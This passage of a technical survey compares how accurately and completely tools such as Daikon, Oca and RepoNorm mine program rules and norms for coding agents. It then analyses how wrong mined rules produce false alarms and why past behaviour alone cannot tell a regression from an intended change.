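Another approach is to show the model similar past cases instead of rules. *Improving Code Reviewer with Atlassian PR Context* describes how the software company Atlassian added this to its automated code reviewer. The tool finds the issue linked to a pull request, searches the same repository for similar past issues, and gives the model the code changes and review comments from those cases.

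In one of Atlassian's examples, the reviewer drew on a past review conversation to comment that a team's test code stored server responses without first validating them. In another, it corrected the type of a function's input because a recent change to a related module had made the same correction.

Atlassian tested the tool on its customers' pull requests in March 2026. Authors changed their code in response to 31.9% of comments from the ordinary reviewer, 36.9% when it also had past code changes and 41.9% when it had past comments as well. The last figure is based on 875 runs and the first on 7,777. If the 875 runs covered only pull requests for which the tool found a similar case, those pull requests may have been more routine than the rest, which could account for some of the improvement. The fact that an author changed the code also doesn't prove that the comment was right.

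The method depends on finding a similar case, and often there is none. In Atlassian's earlier offline test, the tool found past code changes or comments for only 220 of 3,492 benchmark issues. Including other repositories in the search raised this to 245, but Atlassian decided against it because the extra material referred to irrelevant files and frameworks. The measurements don't clearly support that decision. Precision rose by about 2.4 percentage points with either method, while recall rose by about 2.5 points when the tool searched only the same repository and by 0.6 points when it included others. None of these increases was statistically significant.

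Asada and colleagues directly compared original review threads with extracted rules. They took five of Kleene's rules and constructed 20 code changes, 10 of which contained a problem that a reviewer should report. A model reported 3 of the 10 problems without help, 8 when it had the original thread, and 10 when it had the extracted rule. With so few cases, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

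Five of the other changes fell under an exception written in the rule, so they did not need the usual correction. The model still asked for it in four of them when given the thread and in two when given the rule. Written exceptions may therefore be one advantage of extracting a rule, but the researchers built the cases from the rules, which could have biased the comparison in the rules' favour.

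## How often mined rules are right and how many they miss

Three studies of Daikon, which tests templates against program runs, found that 96% (2002), about two thirds (2009) and 24% (2026) of its conditions were right. The studies used different programs and tests, and also different definitions of a right condition. Coverage figures vary too, because nobody has a complete list of a project's important rules and each study has to use its own substitute.

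### What a checker can verify

*Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002) points out that a program has no single correct specification. Researchers can only compare mined rules with a chosen standard, such as the designer's intent or the needs of a particular task.

Nimmer and Ernst tested Daikon's conditions with ESC/Java, a checker that relies on conditions written into the code to look for errors that would stop a Java program, such as reading past the end of an array. They gave it Daikon's conditions for 11 small programs, then made as few changes as possible until it reported no such errors. ESC/Java verified 530 of Daikon's conditions and failed to verify 24, and the researchers had to add 55 that Daikon had not reported. For this task, Daikon's precision was 96% (530/554) and its recall was 91% (530/585).

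All 25 of Daikon's conditions for one of the programs, StackAr, passed. One of them, that no item in the stack is null, held only because the tests never added a null. The checker presumably accepted it because Daikon had also reported that callers never add a null. This standard can therefore count an accident of the tests as a correct rule. It can also exclude correct rules, as in a program for polynomials where the checker failed to verify 10 true conditions.

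The researchers also gave Daikon a lot of help. Some of the original test suites called each method only three or four times, so the researchers extended them, using the conditions that failed to verify to find what was missing. For instance, the tests for dividing polynomials had used negative coefficients only with a numerator of −1. The researchers also left out redundant conditions and any that the checker's language could not express. They warn that unit tests, which try one part of a program on selected boundary cases, lead to very poor conditions. Precision is therefore likely to be much lower than 96% when Daikon is run on a project's existing unit tests.

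### What programmers write themselves

Eiffel programmers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants into their code as "contracts". Researchers had previously used Daikon only with languages that lack contracts, so they could not compare its output with what programmers naturally write (Meyer, 2009, *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines*). *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) makes this comparison for 25 Eiffel classes, for which Daikon produced more than 19,500 conditions.

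Daikon found about 60% of the conditions that programmers had written. About a third of the conditions it inferred were incorrect or irrelevant, but it still produced about five times as many relevant conditions as the programmers had written.

The last figure shows how much recall depends on the list it is measured against. If the programmers wrote 100 conditions, Daikon would find 60 of them and report about 500 relevant conditions in all. Assuming those 500 include the 60, the two lists together contain about 540 relevant conditions. Daikon's recall is 60% against the programmers' list but about 93% against the combined list, where the programmers' recall is about 19%.

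The combined list may not be the better standard, because it weights every relevant condition equally. In *Inferring Better Contracts*, Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) complain that inferred contracts tend to be simple and easy for programmers to write. An agent that can read the code may need those conditions least.

### A blinded comparison of Daikon and Oca

Arvan and colleagues had people rather than a checker judge the conditions. They took 50 conditions from Daikon and 50 from Oca, which uses a language model to propose candidates, across 19 methods in six large Java projects. One researcher removed every sign of which tool had produced each condition and rewrote Daikon's conditions in Java to look like Oca's. Two other researchers then read the code and independently judged each condition.

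The reviewers counted a condition as correct if it followed from what the code does and from the programmer's expressed intent, and as wrong if it had survived only because no test contradicted it. They classed 38 of Daikon's 50 conditions as wrong (76%) and 9 of Oca's (18%).

The two researchers agreed on 89 of the 100 conditions, and a third decided the rest. Since about half of all the conditions were wrong, two people giving random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.89 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.78. Researchers usually regard that as substantial agreement.

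With 50 conditions per tool, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 63% to 86% for Daikon and 10% to 31% for Oca. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because several conditions came from the same method. But the intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 76% is not a reliable estimate of the share of wrong conditions in Daikon's whole output. The researchers deliberately spread their sample of conditions across projects, but one project, Hudi, accounts for 63% of the conditions Daikon reported for the six. For three of the projects, Daikon also had to work from only some of the recorded runs. The omitted runs might have contradicted some of the wrong conditions, although Daikon also reports fewer conditions when it has fewer observations.

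A correct condition in this study can also be trivial. For Spring's convert method, Daikon found only that the call leaves one field unchanged. That condition would presumably count as correct, but it would do little to stop an agent from breaking the method.

### Past bugs as a test of coverage

To find out whether the conditions were useful, Arvan and colleagues tried them on 25 real bugs from Defects4J, the collection that includes Math-105. They followed the same steps for each bug and each tool:

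1. They inferred conditions from the faulty program, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug.
2. They ran those tests and noted which conditions failed.
3. They ran the corrected program's full test suite and kept only the conditions that never failed there.

A tool counted as exposing the bug if at least one condition remained. The third step removes conditions that fail only because an input is new. Suppose the discount function had a bug that appeared only with a discount of 63%. The accidental rule percent ≤ 50 would fail in the second step, but it would fail again in the corrected program, so the third step would remove it.

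The bugs came from five projects, with five bugs each. Oca exposed 9 of the 25 (36%) and Daikon exposed 4 (16%):

| Bugs exposed by | Collections | Math | Codec | Gson | Cli | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oca | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Daikon | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Most of Oca's lead comes from Collections. In the other four projects, Oca exposed 4 of 20 bugs and Daikon exposed 3. So the evidence that Oca's conditions are more useful is much weaker than the evidence that they are more often correct.

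Bug exposure can serve as a partial measure of recall because each bug broke something the program was supposed to do. The 25 bugs are in effect a sample of 25 requirements that mattered, and a tool that exposes 9 of the bugs had some usable form of at least 9 requirements.

But this sample includes a requirement only if somebody broke it and the developers noticed and wrote a test for the failure. It leaves out design constraints that tests can't detect and contribution norms such as adding a changelog entry in Jinja. A program may also depend on many conditions that nobody has broken yet, and an agent could be the first to break one.

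A tool can also get credit for a slightly wrong rule. In Math-105, both tools got credit for a rule that forbids NaN, which is a permitted result.

The experiment overstates how effective the conditions would be in everyday use, because the researchers already had an input that triggers each bug. A project would first have to find such an input, for example with a random input generator. But the test was also harder than guarding against a new regression, because the tools learned from a program that already contained the bug. If any of the remaining tests had triggered the faulty behaviour, the tools would have dropped the right condition. A miner that learns from working code before an agent changes it doesn't have this problem.

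### Specifications written by language models

In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) had language models write complete specifications for 700 small Java programs. A specification succeeded if the verifier OpenJML proved that the program satisfied all of it. To measure completeness, the researchers made mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate faults, and counted how many violated the specification.

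With a plain request, GPT-4o did best, with 11.2% of its specifications passing OpenJML. The best result with any prompt was 16.6%, from DeepSeek-V3, when the prompt broke the task into easier steps. OpenJML rejected 56.8% of DeepSeek-V3's specifications and couldn't decide about the others that didn't pass. The specifications that passed caught 89.6% of the mutants.

That figure overstates completeness because it covers only the programs on which the model succeeded, and the models did best on programs without loops. In the most extreme case, CodeLlama's specifications caught every mutant, but it had succeeded on only one program (0.1% of the total).

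Misu and colleagues found a further problem when they examined a sample of the mutants that such specifications "caught". A postcondition actually ruled out the mutant's result in only 27% of cases. The verifier ran out of time in 32%, and in most of the rest, verification failed for other reasons in the altered code. For one method, even an empty specification caught 9% of the mutants. The measure's absolute values are therefore hard to interpret, but it still ranks specifications sensibly and matched human ratings of completeness more closely than Misu and colleagues' own measure did.

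Models have become much better at passing the verifier. In 2026, Misu and colleagues gave 120 of Le-Cong and colleagues' programs to three coding agents. The most successful agent, which they had built around gpt-6.1-sol, wrote specifications that passed the verifier for 87% of the programs. But only 25% of its specifications also met the three-quarters standard for accepting correct results and rejecting wrong ones. When the agents received scores on both measures as they worked, OpenAI's Codex did best, reaching 41%.

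In one of Misu and colleagues' examples, a specification passes but is inadequate in two ways. The method changeCase swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The model's postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would allow "a" to become "Q". Its precondition excluded characters such as "+", even though the method handles them.

Conditions were more often too weak than too strict. Of the specifications that passed the verifier in the main part of the study, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the correct results, but only 40.1% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Daikon's specifications were especially weak. Of those that passed the verifier, 45.6% accepted every correct result but rejected less than a quarter of the wrong ones.

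### Norms in two settings

RepoNorm is one of the few miners with figures for both precision and coverage, which He et al. measured in two settings. In the default setting, agents receive only the norms that RepoNorm accepts after its own checks. In the other setting, a second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reviews the candidates that RepoNorm leaves undecided and adds those it approves.

| | Accepted norms only | After automated review |
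|---|---|---|
| Entries, over 14 project versions | 1,990 | 6,277 |
| Correct entries in a sample | 258 of 300 (86%) | 451 of 600 (75%) |
| Reference norms fully covered | 35 of 160 (22%) | 84 of 160 (53%) |
| Reference norms partly covered | 28 of 160 (18%) | 41 of 160 (26%) |
| Reference norms not covered | 97 of 160 (61%) | 35 of 160 (22%) |

An entry counts as correct only if all its fields are accurate. This is strict, because an entry with one wrong detail may still give an agent good advice.

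The model GPT-6-Astra judged the entries, so He and colleagues had two people independently check 140 of its judgments. They agreed with each other on 126 entries (90%), and on those they agreed with the model 114 times (90%). That agreement with the model is less impressive than it sounds because most entries are correct, so random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about two thirds of the time. The comparison also leaves out the 14 entries on which the reviewers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. If the model was too generous on all 12 entries where it disagreed with both reviewers, the true precision would be up to about ten points lower, and if it was too strict, higher by a similar amount.

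Coverage is measured against a list of 160 norms, each of which applies to at least one of the benchmark's 121 programming tasks. He and colleagues compiled the list from the projects' documentation, settings, code and tests without looking at RepoNorm's output. They checked a sample of 42 norms and found all of them valid, but they acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

Language models helped compile the list, including GPT-5.6-Sol, the reviewer in the second setting. If GPT-5.6-Sol tends to miss a certain kind of norm, such norms could be absent from both the list and the miner's output, and the coverage figures would be too high. The list is also uneven, with 97 of the 160 norms coming from Jinja and Click (a library for command-line programs) and 6 from tiktoken.

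Partial coverage means that an entry states only part of a norm, such as one of several clauses. Whether such an entry helps depends on which part is missing. In the tiktoken case, an entry that covered only the existing encoding method would have been accurate but would not have prevented the agent's mistake.

In the default setting, 86% precision implies that about 1,700 of the 1,990 entries are correct, though some must repeat one another because the 14 versions come from only six projects. These correct entries fully covered only 35 of the norms that the tasks required, so most of what RepoNorm accepted was correct but had little to do with the tasks.

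### Design constraints without a recall figure

Yu and colleagues had two developers with more than five years' experience examine a random sample of 374 of DesignHunter's 10,885 constraints. The developers judged 90.4% of the sample valid, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74.

A valid constraint may be irrelevant to a particular task, so Yu and colleagues had two other annotators review all 2,458 links their method made between constraints and issues. An annotator approved a link only if the constraint had explicit evidence, was specific enough to check against code and was relevant to the issue. Of these links, 1,787 (73%) passed. An agent would probably select relevant constraints less reliably, since it starts without the reviews and accepted patches that these links were based on.

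Yu and colleagues report no recall for DesignHunter. To measure it, somebody would have to read a set of review discussions, list every design constraint in them and check which ones the tool found. Even that would leave out constraints that reviewers never wrote down. The 90.4% therefore doesn't show whether the tool would find the constraint that matters for a given change.

### Why higher coverage usually costs precision

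A miner that requires a lot of evidence rejects most accidental rules, but it also rejects true rules that have left little evidence. When Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on the polynomial program, it detected three conditions but did not report them, for lack of statistical support, until the researchers added more tests.

Automated review added 4,287 entries to RepoNorm's original set and increased the number of fully covered reference norms by 49. If the precision in the samples holds for all the entries, about 70% of the added ones were correct, compared with 86% of the original ones. The number of incorrect entries would then have risen from about 280 to about 1,560, or from 20 to 111 per project version.

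Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a project uses the rules. A person who reads them as suggestions may lose some time on the incorrect ones but can ignore them, while a check that blocks changes would enforce every rule, including the incorrect ones.

A single rule involves the same tradeoff, because a more exact condition rules out more mistakes but is easier to get wrong or harder to prove. When Misu and colleagues gave Claude Code scores that rewarded stronger postconditions, the share of its specifications that passed the verifier on the 120 programs fell from 68% to 45%, while the share that met the three-quarters standard rose from 23% to 28%.

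Better evidence can improve precision without lowering recall. In *Adversarial Specification Mining*, Kang and Lo (2021) proposed generating new tests designed to contradict the rules a miner has inferred. True rules should survive these tests, so the tests mainly remove accidental rules. Arvan and colleagues describe a recent version in which Balestra and others used a language model to write the tests. These tests removed up to 12% of the invalid conditions and improved precision by up to 7%, with no loss of recall.

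Better candidate rules also help. Oca did better than Daikon on both correctness and bug exposure while reporting about a twentieth as many conditions. The trade-off therefore applies mainly when the miner and its evidence are fixed, and a different miner may improve on both counts.

### Which figures can be compared

The main figures have these standards behind them:

| Study and miner | What "correct" means | Share correct | What stands for the full set | Share covered |
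|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmer and Ernst, Daikon | ESC/Java verified the condition | 96% | Conditions needed to rule out certain errors | 91% |
| Polikarpova and colleagues, Daikon | Correct and relevant | about 67% | Conditions that programmers wrote | about 60% |
| Arvan and colleagues, Daikon | Follows from code and expressed intent | 24% | 25 past bugs | 16% |
| Arvan and colleagues, Oca | Follows from code and expressed intent | 82% | 25 past bugs | 36% |
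| Le-Cong and colleagues, best prompt | OpenJML proved the whole specification | 16.6% | Mutants of the programs that passed | 89.6% |
| He and colleagues, accepted norms | Every field is accurate | 86% | 160 norms relevant to the tasks | 22% |
| He and colleagues, after review | Every field is accurate | 75% | 160 norms relevant to the tasks | 53% |
| Yu and colleagues, DesignHunter | Two developers judged it valid | 90.4% | None | Not measured |

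Comparisons within one study, such as Oca with Daikon or RepoNorm's two settings, are the most reliable because the standard and the programs stay the same. Comparisons between studies can easily mislead. For example, RepoNorm's 86% and Oca's 82% look similar, but RepoNorm used a model to judge norms, such as those about documentation, while Oca used people to judge conditions, such as those on return values.

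Reported accuracy also depends on the unit being graded. Le-Cong and colleagues grade a whole specification, so one false condition makes it fail, whereas Arvan and colleagues grade each condition separately. Suppose a miner reports five conditions for each method, and each condition has an independent 82% chance of being correct. Its precision would be 82% if each condition were graded separately, but its success rate would be only 37% (0.82⁵) if all five had to be correct.

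Even two bug-exposure figures may not be comparable, because they can come from different sets of bugs. The postconditions that Endres and others derived from documentation would have detected 64 of 525 bugs in Defects4J, or 12%. Oca's figure of 36% comes from a smaller set. Arvan and colleagues used only the five latest bugs from each of five projects that both Oca and Daikon could process within 72 hours. They left out ten other projects because Daikon's recording took too long.

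None of these studies ran both an invariant miner and a miner of norms or design constraints on the same project. They therefore do not show whether an agent would get more of the rules it needs from program runs or from a project's documents and reviews.

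## How wrong rules become false alarms

Precision measures what share of the inferred rules are correct, but developers and agents see the warnings those rules produce. A list of mostly correct rules can still produce mostly false warnings, because a wrong rule can fire on many good changes, while a correct rule gives a true warning only when somebody breaks it.

### A calculation with assumed rates

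Suppose an agent changes code covered by 40 mined rules. For illustration, assume that each wrong rule fires on 20% of changes, whether or not the change is acceptable, and that the agent breaks each correct rule 2% of the time. The two precision figures are real: 86% for RepoNorm's accepted norms and 24% for the Daikon conditions that Arvan and colleagues inspected.

| | 86% precision | 24% precision |
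|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | 34.4 | 9.6 |
| Wrong rules | 5.6 | 30.4 |
| True warnings per change | 34.4 × 0.02 = 0.7 | 9.6 × 0.02 = 0.2 |
| False warnings per change | 5.6 × 0.2 = 1.1 | 30.4 × 0.2 = 6.1 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 38% | 3% |

At 86% precision, 14% of the rules are wrong, but 62% of the warnings are false. If the wrong rules fire independently of each other, about 29% of acceptable changes would get no false alarm. At 24% precision, only about one in 900 would. These estimates leave out alarms from correct rules that a change is meant to end, and including them would make the results worse.

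The number of rules doesn't affect the share of true warnings, because it cancels out:

true warnings / false warnings = (correct rules / wrong rules) × (breaking rate / firing rate)

Of the assumptions, then, only the ratio between the two rates matters for this share. Changing either rate by a factor of four gives these results:

| Assumption | True warnings at 86% precision | True warnings at 24% precision |
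|---|---|---|
| As above | 38% | 3% |
| Wrong rules fire on 5% of changes, or the agent breaks 8% of correct rules | 71% | 11% |
| Wrong rules fire on 80% of changes, or the agent breaks 0.5% of correct rules | 13% | 1% |

A more careful agent makes the warnings less trustworthy, because it breaks fewer correct rules while the wrong rules trigger warnings as often as before.

The firing rate is probably the more important of the two assumptions, because it alone determines the number of false alarms and it can vary widely from rule to rule. The accidental rule percent ≤ 50 from the discount example would fire only when somebody tries a larger discount, but a wrong rule about a common operation could fire on almost every change.

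### False alarms in 200 Java projects

*How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) measured the share of false warnings on real code. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues) later gave a fuller account and repeated the study on other projects.

The researchers collected 182 rules about Java's standard library that earlier researchers had written by hand from its documentation. One requires a program to lock certain shared collections while it goes through their items. The researchers also used 17 rules that a miner had inferred from recorded runs. They then ran the tests of 200 open-source projects under JavaMOP, a tool that watches a program's calls and reports any that break a rule. All the tests passed, so the warnings concerned code that appeared to work.

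The researchers set aside 21 hand-written rules that were faulty, could not reveal a functional bug or did not say where a breach occurred. They inspected all 652 warnings from the other hand-written rules and a random 200 of the 1,141 from the mined rules. In most cases two people judged each warning independently, and a third confirmed any that they considered a bug. They could not decide about 22 warnings. The rest came out as follows:

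| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged | 640 | 190 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 (83%) | 186 (98%) |

Some of the bugs were duplicates. The researchers sent the projects' developers fixes for 95 distinct bugs, and by the time of the fuller account the developers had accepted 76 and rejected 3. These responses are good support for the verdicts on real bugs, but the verdicts on false alarms rest on the researchers' own judgement. The researchers counted harmless misuse of the library as a false alarm.

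Half of all the false alarms from hand-written rules came from three rules. Java programs often go through a collection with an iterator, whose `next()` method fetches the next item and whose `hasNext()` method checks whether there is one. The rule that a program must call `hasNext()` before `next()` raised 150 false alarms and found 4 real bugs. Two rules against unnecessarily closing a data stream raised another 113 false alarms and found no bugs.

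The second study applied only hand-written rules to 18 larger, more actively maintained projects. The researchers inspected all 742 warnings, and again about 86% were false.

The mined rules did badly even though the researchers had chosen them from a collection of 223, leaving out rules that were too large to understand, concerned graphics libraries few of the projects used, or imposed an order on unrelated calls. Other researchers had reported only 49% false alarms with rules from the same collection, but they used 12 benchmark programs, filtered out some of the warnings, and did not report the bugs to developers.

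These percentages describe warnings about existing code, so they aren't estimates for coding agents. A tool that checks an agent's change could ignore any warning that the old code already produced. New code may also contain more real mistakes than code that developers have been using for years. Both differences would raise the share of true warnings.

### Where wrong rules come from

Many mined rules are wrong because the recorded runs never included certain inputs or actions. One rule in Legunsen and colleagues' study forbade calling `hasNext()` twice in a row. Repeated calls are harmless, since the method only checks whether there is another item, but presumably none of the recorded runs contained them.

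Coincidence can also produce wrong rules. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) describes code that first records whether a file is an archive and then whether it is a symbolic link (a pointer to another file). A miner could infer that the calls must come in this order, but when the researchers swapped them, the tests still passed. More runs of the same code would not reveal the mistake, because they would all repeat the order a programmer happened to choose.

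A rule can also be right in some cases but apply too widely. One hand-written rule forbids a program from changing a map (a table of keys and values) while going through its entries. Adding a new key at that point can cause an error, but replacing the value of an existing key is safe. The rule forbids both, and all nine of its warnings that Legunsen and colleagues inspected were false. The rule about `hasNext()` has a similar fault. A program that has just checked that a list isn't empty can safely fetch its first item, but the rule still requires a call to `hasNext()`.

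Copied code can make a coincidence look like a well-supported rule. If programmers make 20 copies of a loop that prints each item, a miner that counts examples will find 20 cases where a print command follows `hasNext()`, even though programs don't have to print the items.

Finally, a bad habit can be common enough to look like a rule. When a Java program writes data through one stream into another, some of the data may stay in the first stream until the program flushes it, which sends the data on. Reading the result before the flush can miss the end of the data. Legunsen and colleagues found 33 tests in Joda-Time, a widely used library for dates and times, that read the result without flushing first. A miner that learned from these tests could infer that reading comes directly after writing, and then warn about code that correctly adds the flush. The developers accepted fixes for all 33,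 though they wrote that they were not convinced one such fix was necessary.

A correct rule can still cause false alarms if the check for it is faulty. In the game library PlayN, a method flushed the stream automatically, but JavaMOP's check detected flushes only on certain types of object and missed this one. Legunsen and colleagues also thought the code had a bug until a PlayN developer explained how the method worked.

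### Giving more weight to better code

Miners that treat all code as equally good evidence infer wrong rules from copied code and bad habits. In *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, Le Goues and Weimer (2009) weight code by signs of its quality. They use the project's history to measure how recently and often programmers changed each line, and what share of the project's commits came from the last person to change it. Other signs include how readable the code is, whether it looks copied and how often the program is likely to run it.

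Their miner looks for rules of the form "a call to `a` must be followed by a call to `b`". It lists up to 20 possible paths through each method without running the program, and measures the quality of the code along each path. Paths that follow a true rule should tend to have better code than paths that break it, but there is no reason to expect this difference when the pattern is a coincidence.

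*Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2012) gives an example from Ptolemy II, a program for designing models. One true rule in that project is that code that gets permission to read data must later report that it has finished reading. The code paths that followed this rule had last changed, on average, around revision 15,400 of 29,300, and the paths that broke it around revision 20,900. The paths that followed the rule had gone longer without needing a correction. For a false rule with a similar score in Engler and colleagues' ranking, the paths that followed the rule had changed more recently than the paths that broke it.

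The miner combines these signs with counts of how often the code follows each candidate. Le Goues and Weimer set the weights by regression on rules that people had already labelled as valid or wrong. They then chose either a cutoff that balances precision and recall or one that maximises precision. On seven Java programs with more than 800,000 lines in total, the results in 2009 were:

| Miner | Valid rules | Wrong rules | Methods that break a valid rule |
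|---|---|---|---|
| Engler and colleagues' ranking, without human guidance | 13 | 2,508 (99%) | 50 |
| Weimer's earlier miner | 68 | 567 (89%) | 426 |
| Quality weights, balanced | 49 | 107 (69%) | 740 |
| Quality weights, precise | 20 | 1 (5%) | 265 |

The percentages, which Le Goues and Weimer call false positive rates, are the shares of rules that are wrong. The share of false warnings is unknown because the researchers did not check whether the methods in the last column contained real bugs.

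The precise version reported less than a third as many valid rules as the earlier miner, but those rules flagged 62% as many methods. The loss may therefore be smaller than the drop in rules suggests for a project that wants to catch mistakes people actually make, but it is severe for a project that wants a complete list of what an agent must preserve.

Discarding poor code is less effective than weighting it. When the earlier miner received only the best quarter of the paths, it found 306 wrong rules instead of 683, but also only 39 valid rules instead of 75, so the share of rules that were wrong hardly changed.

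In 2012, the researchers extended the test to 12 programs. Of the rules the balanced version found, 63% were wrong, while the precise version found only one wrong rule, or 3% of its total. The code's change history was now the most useful sign of quality. The author's share of commits, which had made no measurable difference in 2009, also helped. Because the results differed so much between the two sets of programs, a project should not assume that the published weights will suit its own code.

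The one wrong rule said that a program that begins a database transaction must later commit it, which makes its changes permanent. But a program may also cancel a transaction, for example after an error, so an agent whose code correctly does this could get a false alarm. At the rates assumed in the calculation, about one in four warnings would be false even if only 3% of the rules were wrong.

### What other remedies cost in recall

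A project can also keep only the rules that have already produced at least one correct warning. When Hora and colleagues, who mined replacements for outdated calls, tried this, the share of correct warnings rose from 35% to 58% in Tomcat and from 18% to 30% in Lucene. In Legunsen and colleagues' first study, the same filter would have removed 31 rules and 280 false alarms without missing any bugs, though 69% of the remaining warnings would still have been false. Removing the `hasNext()` rule as well would have lowered that share to 49% but missed 4 bugs.

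These gains come from judging rules by results that are already known, which hides the bugs a filter would miss in later use. In Legunsen and colleagues' second study, 14 of the 95 warnings that the researchers classed as bugs came from three rules that had found no bugs in the first study. A filter that kept only rules with a past success would have missed all 14. The same problem would affect rules about rare but serious mistakes, which may not have caught a bug yet.

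Gabel and Su look for counterexamples by breaking each rule on purpose. If a miner reports that call a must come before call b, their tool delays a until just after b and runs the program's tests. If the tests pass, the order was apparently unnecessary and the tool rejects the rule. They applied this to 7,848 mined rules from ten Java programs:

- The tool rejected 4,303 rules because the tests passed with the calls in the wrong order.
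- It found no way to break 963 rules and dismissed them as unimportant.
- In 1,845 cases the program crashed before reaching the second call. The tool classed these rules as probably wrong, but the researchers had less confidence in this verdict.
- It kept the remaining 737, or 9%, because breaking them caused a failure.

The whole process took two weeks of computing time. Gabel and Su checked 25 of the 4,303 rejected rules by hand and found that the tool was right about all of them. With a sample this small, the error rate could still be as high as about 11%, which would mean the tool rejected nearly 500 true rules. The 1,845 uncertain cases may contain more true rules.

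This method also has a drawback for coding agents, because it keeps a rule only if the tests fail when somebody breaks it, and an agent can run those tests anyway. The surviving rules might still help the agent avoid a mistake in new code or understand why a test failed. But the method would discard rules that the tests don't cover, which are the ones a miner is most useful for finding. Generating new inputs for the unchanged program, as Kang and Lo proposed, should keep those rules.

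Pradel and Gross (2012), in *Leveraging test generation and specification mining for automated bug detection*, also generate tests to mine rules and to check them. They designed their method to report no false alarms. Legunsen and colleagues, in a survey of earlier work, list 54 bugs found and a false alarm rate of zero for this method on ten programs. However, nobody had reported those bugs to the programs' developers, and the count doesn't show how many bugs the method missed.

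Another remedy is to require independent support, as RepoNorm does by not counting copies separately. Any loss of recall must come from rules with only one source, but none of these studies measured it separately. Tiktoken's repair for surrogate codes, for example, was in a single method. A miner that required a second implementation would have missed it, although the comment beside the code could count as further evidence.

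Human review can, in principle, remove wrong rules without losing correct ones, but it is slow. Legunsen and colleagues' reviewers each spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a warning. The researchers estimate that the whole process, including preparing fixes and discussing them with developers, took 1,200 hours, or nearly 13 hours for each bug they submitted.

People can't always tell from reading a rule how it will perform, although reviewing only the rules would be quicker. The `hasNext()` rule is a standard teaching example in this field, but it gave false alarms 97% of the time. The people who wrote the rules had labelled each one by how serious a breach would be. In the first study, the rules labelled most serious had a higher share of false alarms (91%) than those in the middle category (77%). Reviewers would probably do better if they saw a sample of each rule's warnings.

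### Why false alarms may affect agents differently

Developers in the four projects that Hora and colleagues studied left most warnings from general-purpose checkers unfixed, and the researchers argue that large numbers of false warnings discredit such tools. Developers may also reject changes that satisfy a rule but make the code worse. In Legunsen and colleagues' second study, developers of the image library ImgLib2 rejected 15 fixes that added checks before fetching items. At least two of the developers agreed with the idea but thought that adding the checks everywhere would complicate the code.

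These studies did not test coding agents, so the rest of this comparison is reasoning. The main danger with people is that they stop paying attention and miss true warnings. An agent may instead obey a false one. If a check that percent ≤ 50 failed, an agent might make the discount function reject larger discounts. The warning would disappear, but customers with a 60% discount would get an error. So obeying a false alarm can cause a regression, whereas ignoring it leaves the code unchanged.

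A developer who has seen the same false alarm several times will remember it, but an agent that starts each task without a record of earlier ones could spend time on it repeatedly or make the same unnecessary change in many places. Those changes would then enter the project's history, where a miner could count them as new evidence for the wrong rule.

A moderate number of false alarms may be easier for an agent to handle than for a person. An agent can read the relevant code, write a small test and compare the result with the documentation, and it doesn't get bored with repeated warnings. This advantage would depend on the agent being allowed to conclude that a rule is wrong, and on its being right when it does.

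## Telling a regression from an intended change

A mined rule describes a project as it was before a change. If new code breaks the rule, that may be a mistake or the purpose of the change.

Most differences in behaviour between old and new versions of code are intended. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) examined 164 such differences in pull requests to Python libraries and judged 139 of them intended. A check that warned about every difference would have been wrong in 85% of these cases.

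### Why past behaviour cannot settle the question

In the earlier discount example, percent ≤ 50 was an accident of the tests. Suppose instead that the shop really does cap its discounts at 50%, and that the function enforces the cap:

```
def discount(price, percent):
    if percent > 50:
        raise ValueError("discount too large")
    return price - price * percent // 100
```

Now percent ≤ 50 holds whenever the function returns a price, and it is a correct rule. A coding agent then deletes the two lines that enforce it, so a 60% discount on 1000 cents gives 400 cents instead of an error.

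There are at least two ways this could have happened. The shop's owner may have decided to allow larger discounts and asked the agent for them. Or the owner may have asked the agent to simplify the function, and the agent removed a check that looked unnecessary. The deletion is an intended change in the first case and a regression in the second, but no check that relies only on past behaviour and the new code can tell them apart:

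1. Until the change, the code, tests, commits and recorded runs are the same in both cases, so a miner infers the same rules.
2. The patch is also the same, so the new code does the same thing for every input.
3. A check that uses only this information therefore has the same evidence in both cases and can only give the same answer.
4. The right answers differ, so the check is wrong in one of the cases.

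Recording more runs wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both cases. The check needs information about what the owner wanted.

Past data can still make one explanation more likely. If the owner has raised the cap every year, another increase is plausible. The project's records might also contain a plan to abolish the cap. That could settle the matter, but a plan is a statement of intent rather than a pattern in past behaviour.

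Some failures seem recognizable without a statement of intent. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, describe an "implicit oracle", which covers things no software should do, such as crash or run out of memory. This oracle covers few of the rules a miner reports, and an error message is sometimes the correct behavior. In one regression Pradel found, a statistical function in SciPy, a scientific computing library, stopped raising the required error when it received only one sample.

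A change can also make a rule obsolete for code it doesn't touch. Harman and colleagues give the example of a function that can't handle null and a test that fails whenever a caller passes null to that function. If a developer later makes the function handle null, the test will give false alarms about callers that are now correct.

### Retiring rules through tests, history and waivers

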